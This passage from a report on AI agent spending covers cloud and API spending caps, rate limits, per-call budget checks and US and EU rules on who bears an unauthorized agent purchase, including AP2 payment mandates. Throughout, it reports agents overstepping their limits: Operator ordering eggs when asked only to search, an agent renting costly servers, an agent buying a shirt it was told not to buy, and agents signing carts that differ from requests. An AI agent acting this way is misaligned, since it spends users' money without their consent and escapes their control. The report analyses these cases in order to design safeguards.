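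These caps can also rise without a request. Google moves an account to the second tier once it has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first payment, without asking whether the customer meant to spend the money. A loop that runs through a weekend on automatic top-ups could therefore help raise the account's cap from $250 to $2,000.

### Prepaid credit that refills itself

Prepaid credit caps spending only if the service stops when the money runs out, but OpenAI turns on automatic top-up by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* describes a default first purchase of $10, an automatic refill whenever the balance falls below a threshold, and an optional monthly limit on refills. A customer who accepts the defaults and leaves that limit blank can be charged for repeated refills without a monthly cap.

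With a monthly refill limit, the most that an agent can spend is roughly:

maximum spending = starting balance + monthly refill limit

A customer with $10 in credit and a refill limit of $40 would risk about $50 a month. Manual purchases do not count towards the limit. OpenAI also warns that usage may continue briefly after the balance reaches zero, and it takes the shortfall from the next purchase.

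Albergotti's nearly 100 refills came through the Codex app, whose settings may differ from those for API accounts, but the problem there was also the lack of a refill limit. Without automatic top-ups, dev112's scripts would have stopped soon after using up his existing credit.

Anthropic's customers have to set up automatic top-up themselves, according to the company's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Google also leaves it off by default, but recommends turning it on to avoid interruptions. That advice makes sense for a business whose customers rely on the service, but a hobbyist testing an agent would usually be better off letting the service stop.

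### Limits per minute and per call

Rate limits restrict how many requests or tokens an account can use each minute. Anthropic intends its limits partly to reduce accidental overspending, but they are high. On the lowest standard tier, an account can use up to 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute with Claude Opus 5.5, which comes to $16 a minute at ordinary prices. An agent using the full allowance would reach the tier's $500 monthly cap in about half an hour.

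On the highest standard tier, the same model could cost $80 a minute. The real maximum is higher, because text read from the cache costs money but does not count towards the rate limit. Anthropic also restricts sudden increases in usage, which could slow a new loop for its first few minutes, but the rate can still rise towards the ordinary limit.

Many developers also limit the length of each reply or the price of each call, but these limits don't restrict the number of calls. The accounting agent with the $50,000 bill needed a limit for the whole run. It spent an average of $3.33 per call, so a limit of $4 per call might have allowed nearly all of its calls.

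Anthropic does not charge for failed requests, so a program that keeps retrying after its account reaches a cap adds nothing to the bill. But if the connection times out during a request that would have succeeded, Anthropic still charges for it. An agent that stops waiting for slow replies and resends the requests may therefore incur two charges for each answer.

### Rate of spending times delay

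The loss after a bill should have stopped growing depends on two numbers:

loss = rate of spending × delay before it stops

The delay before an agent's spending stops includes the time before the charge appears, the time before someone notices it, and the time they take to stop the agent. A hard cap removes the wait for someone to notice and shortens the time needed to stop the agent. A rate limit slows the spending instead.

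The table applies the formula to three of the documented bills and three possible delays. It assumes that spending continues at the average rate, although the accounting agent would probably have stopped or broken something within a day.

| Case | Average rate | Loss in 10 minutes | Loss in 12 hours | Loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent, about $50,000 in under an hour | $50,000 an hour | $8,300 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
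| DN42 scan, $6,531 in a day | $272 an hour | $45 | $3,270 | $6,530 |
| Amazon's author matching, $1.8 million in five months | $500 an hour | $83 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

The accounting agent needed an automatic stop, and even a ten-minute delay in stopping it would have cost more than the whole DN42 bill. The Gemini API's project caps can act ten minutes late, and a developer objects in a forum post titled *Feature Request* that a code loop could cost thousands of dollars in that time. This is true at the accounting agent's rate, but at the DN42 agent's rate the delay would cost less than $50. Google also warns that long-running agent sessions can overrun the project cap, so the delay may not be the only problem.

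Amazon's project spent faster than the DN42 agent, at about $12,000 a day, but much slower controls could still have limited the overspending. Someone assigned to check the spending every day could have stopped the project within a day of its using up its implied budget of $188,000, at a total of about $200,000. A weekly check would have kept the total below about $272,000.

In larger organisations, often no one is responsible for monitoring what agents spend. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, says in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. Forcepoint sells security products, but the division of labour she describes would explain how a project could overspend for five months when no attack or software crash drew attention to it.

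The DN42 case falls between the two. A person could have acted in time if they had learned about the servers when the agent rented them rather than when the billing data arrived. AWS's activity log records a new server within minutes (InfoQ, 2026). An alert on the rental could have limited the loss to $45 if the operator had responded within ten minutes, or to about $2,200 if they had slept for eight hours first.

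It would have been better still for the agent to ask for approval before renting the servers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. If the operator had seen the price of five large servers in an approval request, they could have asked why the agent needed them.

### A cap checked before every call

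The accounting agent's figures can also be used to work out how quickly a better limit could have acted. If its software had a $700 cap and checked recorded spending before every call, a call could start only when the total was below $700.

If the agent made one call at a time, 210 calls at $3.33 would total $699.30. The check would allow one more, and spending would stop at $702.63. Anthropic's Agent SDK allows the same small overrun.

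But the agent made about 4.2 calls a second. If each took ten seconds, about 42 would be in progress at any moment, and the software would not know the cost of a call until it finished. When the 211th call finished and the check began to refuse new ones, another 41 would still be running. They would add about $137, for a final bill of about $839. In general:

final spending < cap + (calls in progress at once × highest cost per call)

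The agent would have stopped after about a minute. The company would have avoided more than $49,000 of the bill, even though spending would have exceeded the "hard" cap by nearly 20 percent.

Software can also prevent the overrun by reserving money for each call before it starts. It counts the tokens in the prompt, sets a maximum length for the reply and calculates the most the call could cost. It refuses the call if the recorded spending plus all the reserved amounts would exceed $700. The agent may have to wait for other calls to finish and release the money they did not use, but it cannot go over the cap if the software uses the correct prices.

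Some companies already check spending this way through a gateway, a service that passes requests to the model. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a daily, weekly or monthly cap for each developer. The gateway checks the cap on every request and, once a developer has passed it, blocks the next request. A daily cap is especially useful for agents, because an agent that overspends one night uses up one day's allowance instead of the whole month's. The gateway would not have stopped dev112's scripts, though, because they called OpenAI directly.

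### Shared keys and written instructions

Dev112 wanted the control to apply to the key itself, but providers usually apply limits to larger units. OpenAI applies them to an organisation or project and Anthropic to an organisation or workspace, while Google says Gemini API keys have no billing settings of their own. If an agent shares a project with a company's public website, a low cap may stop the website, and a cap high enough to keep the website running may be too high to limit the agent's spending. Giving the agent a separate project with its own key and a cap of, say, $30 would avoid this problem.

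Separate keys also make an unusual charge easier to trace. Cloudflare (2026), which sells a gateway with spending limits, describes companies that give every engineer the same key and then cannot tell who spent the money. Improvado had the same problem with its shared key.

Improvado had also relied on a written instruction instead of an enforced limit. Such an instruction is still worth writing, but it is safer to keep the key out of the agent's reach or have the provider reject the key once spending reaches a set amount. The agent's credentials should not include permission to change that limit. OpenAI and Google Cloud restrict who can edit limits, but this offers little protection if the user gives the agent an administrator's login.

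### The case against hard caps

A spending cap applies whether the charges come from a runaway agent or a busy day. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt a working service, and when a prepaid Gemini account runs out of credit, every key in every linked project stops working at once. A shop that takes $2,000 an hour would lose $8,000 in sales during a four-hour outage, which is more than the DN42 operator's entire bill. According to nocode.tech, AWS has long argued that stopping a service in the middle of a transaction can do more harm than a high bill.

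The figures that trigger a cap may also be wrong. nocode.tech describes a fault in AWS's cost estimates in July 2026, during which one user with an $18 budget received a warning that costs had reached 78 million. If the user had set up an automatic budget action, the same error could have shut down working servers. The article relies partly on an online comment, so it is weak evidence of how many customers the fault affected, but any control that acts on an estimate carries this risk. Google Cloud's caps can also trigger early without a fault, because the estimates usually ignore discounts. For a customer with a 30 percent discount, a $1,000 cap would take effect when the actual cost was $700.

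One answer is to act in stages. AWS News' *Introducing Budget Controls for AWS* (2025) describes a free tool that sends an alert at 80 percent of a budget and acts at 90 percent. The customer labels each resource in advance with "Inform", "Stop" or "Terminate". A company could choose "Inform" for its shop's database and "Stop" for a test server, so that an overrun would shut down the test server but not the database. The tool still relies on AWS's late billing data, so it suits a bill that grows over days better than one that grows over minutes.

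Another option is to pause and ask a person whether to continue. AWS lets customers require manual approval before a budget action runs, but spending continues while the request waits, so an agent working overnight can keep spending until someone responds. It is safer to stop the agent first and then ask whether to restart it. A research agent can usually wait until morning without much harm. OpenAI's hard limit works this way, since requests can resume after someone raises it. Cloudflare's gateway also offers an option between stopping and continuing. It blocks requests at the limit by default, but customers can have it reroute them instead.

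Simon Willison, quoted by Heaton, wants hard caps to become the default on "pretty much everything", because coding agents make it easy to start software without noticing that it calls paid services. The risk that a cap will cause an outage is a good reason to let established businesses raise or remove it, but a much weaker reason to leave a new account or an experimental agent uncapped, since an outage there would rarely affect customers.

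If someone manually lifts a Google Cloud spending cap to restore a service, the cap will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An employee who lifts the cap on the 3rd without raising the amount or finding the cause could leave the same agent free to spend for the rest of the month.

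## Payment rules and who bears the loss

Fowler's card was charged $31.43 for eggs he had not agreed to buy. Whether a customer can make someone else bear such a cost depends partly on whether a charge counts as unauthorized when the customer gave access to the account but did not approve the purchase. This question is much older than AI agents. American law has one test for credit cards and another for bank transfers, and European law has a third.

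### Credit cards

Regulation Z, a federal rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use is unauthorized only if it is "by a person, other than the cardholder", that person lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the cardholder "receives no benefit". Each part of this definition is hard to apply to a purchase like the eggs.

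Software is not a legal person, so a bank could argue that Operator was Fowler's tool and that the purchase was his own. Fowler could reply that OpenAI is a legal person, and that it used his card because it ran the remote browser that placed the order.

It is even harder to say whether Operator had authority to order the eggs. Fowler gave it actual authority to look for prices, which does not imply permission to order. But apparent authority depends on how the situation looks to the other party. Instacart could see a logged-in customer with a saved card, but not that he had only asked Operator to "find" eggs. State law determines whether that is enough for apparent authority, so the answer could vary by state.

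A cardholder can bear the loss even if the person using the card had no actual permission. In an appeal published by FindLaw, both sides agreed that Moore, the card user, had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card, but the court still had to decide whether Moore had apparent authority. The card users in that case and in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, published by Justia, were human, so neither case settles how a court would treat an AI agent.

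Fowler also received the eggs. He could argue that he got no benefit from overpriced eggs he didn't want, but that argument would be weaker if he ate them.

The banks' best support is an official comment on the rule. It says that a cardholder who gives someone, such as a relative, a card and permission to make purchases is liable even if that person exceeds the permission, until the cardholder tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's charges. The comment fits the case of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a filter for under $40 and finds that it paid $46. It fits Fowler's case less well because he had not authorized Operator to buy anything.

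Another comment rules out all liability when someone without authority orders over the Internet using only the card's details. Fowler would therefore owe the full $31.43 if the order was authorized and nothing if it was not, so the $50 limit would not have affected him.

An issuer must reasonably investigate a disputed charge before holding the customer liable for it. Suggested steps include comparing the charge with the customer's usual purchases and checking where the goods were sent. These checks would help expose a thief who ships goods to another city, but they would help less in Fowler's case because the eggs went to his own address. His conversation with Operator would be better evidence, and the issuer may ask what authority the card's user had.

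Companies can have less protection, because an issuer that provides ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree on different liability terms with that organisation. A company should therefore read its card agreement before giving an agent one of those cards.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorized if another person made it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. The definition does not mention apparent authority, which would help Fowler.

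But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Unlike the comment on credit cards, this exclusion can apply even if the consumer handed over the means of payment without permitting any purchases.

The CFPB defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access" to the account, provided it can be used to start a transfer. A user who types a debit card number into a chat with an agent has probably furnished one, if the agent or its developer counts as a person. Fowler's case would be less clear even if he had used a debit card, because he logged in to a shop that already held the number. His password was for the shop account, but it also let Operator charge the card.

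Under Regulation E, a consumer's share of an unauthorized loss can rise from $50 to $500 if they are slow to report a lost card. If they leave a statement unchallenged for more than 60 days, their liability for later unauthorized transfers has no limit. A bank can impose these losses only if it has given the consumer certain information beforehand, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

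### Whether the shop has a contract

Even if a bank refunds a charge, the customer may still owe the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Under UETA, these programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs had agreed to.

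The official commentary treats such a program as a tool, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the result. This suggests that Fowler had a contract with Instacart for the eggs. However, the drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They anticipated that AI might one day act autonomously and left room for courts to adapt the definition, so a court might not treat Operator exactly like a 1999 ordering program.

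UETA also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake. A customer who orders ten cartons instead of one on a site with no review page might qualify. Fowler probably would not, because Operator made the mistake while acting for him.

### Consent in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove otherwise, and a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

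This test looks better for a customer in Fowler's position, because it depends on his consent, not on how Operator appeared to Instacart. EU banks also usually have to check a customer's identity in two ways before an online payment, and they must tie the customer's approval to the amount and the recipient. An approval request on his phone could have stopped the order while he was away from his computer. But banks can skip this check for some payments of up to €30, and the eggs cost about €30.

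An EU customer could still bear the loss. The bank might argue that the customer agreed in advance to payments by the agent. A customer who gives an agent their banking password may also have been grossly negligent, which can make them liable for the whole loss.

### Banks and their critics

KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others were urging customers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents. According to the banks, customers who authorize an agent to make purchases may have to pay if the agent misunderstands them.

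Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Painter wants agents to verify their users' identity again before they act, and his company sells a similar service.

The argument for consumers is that giving an agent access to an account is not the same as approving a purchase. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, a professor of artificial intelligence, gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, and the payment service has a record of the charge, but only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy.

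If the agent used a login that the user approved weeks earlier, the login is good evidence that the user gave the agent access, but not that they wanted the shirt.

The banks' position is stronger when the user has asked the agent to buy something. The comment on exceeded authority supports it, and an issuer can hardly refund every customer who is disappointed with an agent's choice. Their position is much weaker when the user asked only for a search, as with the purchases of Luitel's shirt and Fowler's eggs. Under Regulation E, though, even these users might bear the loss if they had given the agent a debit card.

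### American Express's promise

A card issuer can absorb losses that the law would let it pass on to customers. In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which is supposed to cover the difficult case where a customer authorizes an agent to buy something and the agent gets the purchase wrong.

The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly generous about the amount. Cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. But several conditions apply:

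- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its software for agents.
- American Express must have received the customer's purchase intent, a record of what they wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that intent.
- The customer must first have tried to return the item, where possible.

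American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. An agent's error is obvious if it pays $46 against a recorded limit of $40, but American Express may be unable to verify an error if the agent was asked for the best filter under $40 and chose a terrible one.

American Express's protection would not have helped Fowler, because Operator sent the company no purchase intent and the protection applies when the customer has authorized an agent to purchase. An agent that buys when told only to search might never send the intent that a claim requires, unless American Express accepts an instruction not to buy as an intent.

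The protection was also not yet available in spring 2026. American Express was promising it "in the future" and had not finished the specification for registering agents or published the full terms. Kiplinger nevertheless describes American Express as the only card provider "offering protection against incorrect AI buys". Before relying on the cover, a customer would need to check that it has started and that their agent is on the list.

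### How a payment mandate works

A payment mandate is a signed digital record of what a user allowed an agent to buy. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system for creating these records. It has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the record into a Checkout Mandate, which covers the order, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money.

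Suppose the user is present when the agent finds a filter. The purchase then takes these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the finished checkout.
2. An approval screen shows the order and the payment to the user, who approves them with, for example, a fingerprint.
3. The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to the wallet that holds the card details. The wallet checks it and supplies a payment token, a stand-in for the card. The card network may check the mandate too.
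4. The agent sends the token and the signed Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the order is the one it created and starts the payment.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A code calculated from the shop's checkout links the two mandates. If someone changed the price afterwards, the code would no longer match. AP2 also requires the approval screen to be ordinary software, not a language model.

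If the user wants to leave, they sign conditions instead of a finished order. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms it before leaving. The main differences are:

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | A finished order and its payment | Conditions for an order and its payment |
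| Who signs the finished order | The user | The agent |
| What the shop checks | That the order matches its own checkout | Also that the shop and the items meet the conditions |
| What the wallet and any card network check | That the mandate is valid for this payment | Also that the payment meets the conditions |

One condition in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is an amount range, which sets the price ceiling. If the user signs a maximum of $40 and the filter costs $46 with delivery, the wallet should return an error instead of a payment token. For repeated purchases, the user can add a total budget. With a ceiling of $40 per order and a budget of $100, two $40 orders would go through, but the wallet would reject a third because only $20 would remain.

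Users can also limit the agent to certain sellers or items, and AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows. If the conditions leave too much open, the seller can ask the user to come back and decide. An early version of AP2 describes a user who wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The seller has three suitable sets of seats and can either ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest. Asking avoids some returns, but it also gives the user a chance to abandon the purchase, so sellers won't always want to ask.

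Fowler wanted only a price search, so he would not have signed a mandate, and a shop that required one would have refused the order. But the order would still have gone through at a shop that accepts ordinary orders from a logged-in account with a saved card.

### Evidence without a rule for the loss

Price ceilings work much better than descriptions of what the user wants. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) gives the example of a $400 limit on a flight, which blocks a $450 ticket but allows a $380 ticket to the wrong airport. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) found that agents could produce validly signed carts that did not match the user's request.

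AP2's records can still show what happened. If the agent chose blue shoes instead of red and the user approved the order, the signed Checkout Mandate shows the blue shoes. If the user was away and had signed conditions that allowed only red ones, the records show that the order violated those conditions. The user has a much better case in the second dispute, but AP2 does not determine who must refund the user.

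Luitel made this criticism in August 2026, in an article that Stuff also published as *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026). He writes that AP2 "does not decide who bears the loss". It also does not specify how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. He is right, as AP2's own documents show. The early version suggests which evidence would matter in common disputes, but only as a guide, and it leaves liability to the payment networks.

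Better evidence may even hurt some users. People in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the unrequested purchases. With AP2, each careless approval would leave a signed record that the shop could use against the customer. This is fair if the approval screen was clear and the customer didn't read it, but it makes the screen's design much more important.

The signature also may not prove that the user agreed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a version in which the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user approves. The shop then has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed, even though the provider has an interest in the outcome of the dispute if its software caused the error.

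Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that appears in the records of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service. The shop would check the user's limits before the sale, so an instruction not to buy would block the checkout. This would have prevented the egg purchase in Fowler's case, but it requires shops to turn away orders they could otherwise accept.

American officials have also concentrated on records. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. NIST's February draft paper on agent identity leaves consumers' agents for possible later work. Neither KSL nor Luitel cites a court ruling or regulator's guidance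 on who must pay when an AI agent buys something without approval.

### Limits on the card

A user who cannot be sure of a refund can limit what the agent can spend. Some banks and card services offer virtual cards, which are separate card numbers linked to the customer's account. A single-use virtual card stops working after one purchase. It could prevent an agent from paying twice for the same item, one of the two most common errors in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it would not have prevented the egg purchase.

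A card restricted to one merchant limits where the agent can shop. If Operator's only card had been locked to Mercato, it could not have paid Instacart. A $10 spending limit would also have blocked the order at any shop. These restrictions work only if the agent cannot use another card, so the user also has to remove the cards already saved in the shop account.

Kiplinger reports Painter's advice to give agents read-only access or to set up a separate checking account with a small balance. An account holding $25 could not have paid for the eggs unless the bank allowed an overdraft. But its debit card would come under Regulation E, so the user might have more trouble recovering the $25 than with a credit card. A virtual credit card with a low limit also caps the loss, and the credit card rules still apply.

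Card limits are less useful for metered services that bill after the work is done. If a cloud company charges a card with a $50 limit for $6,531 of server time, the bank will decline the payment, but the customer still owes the money.
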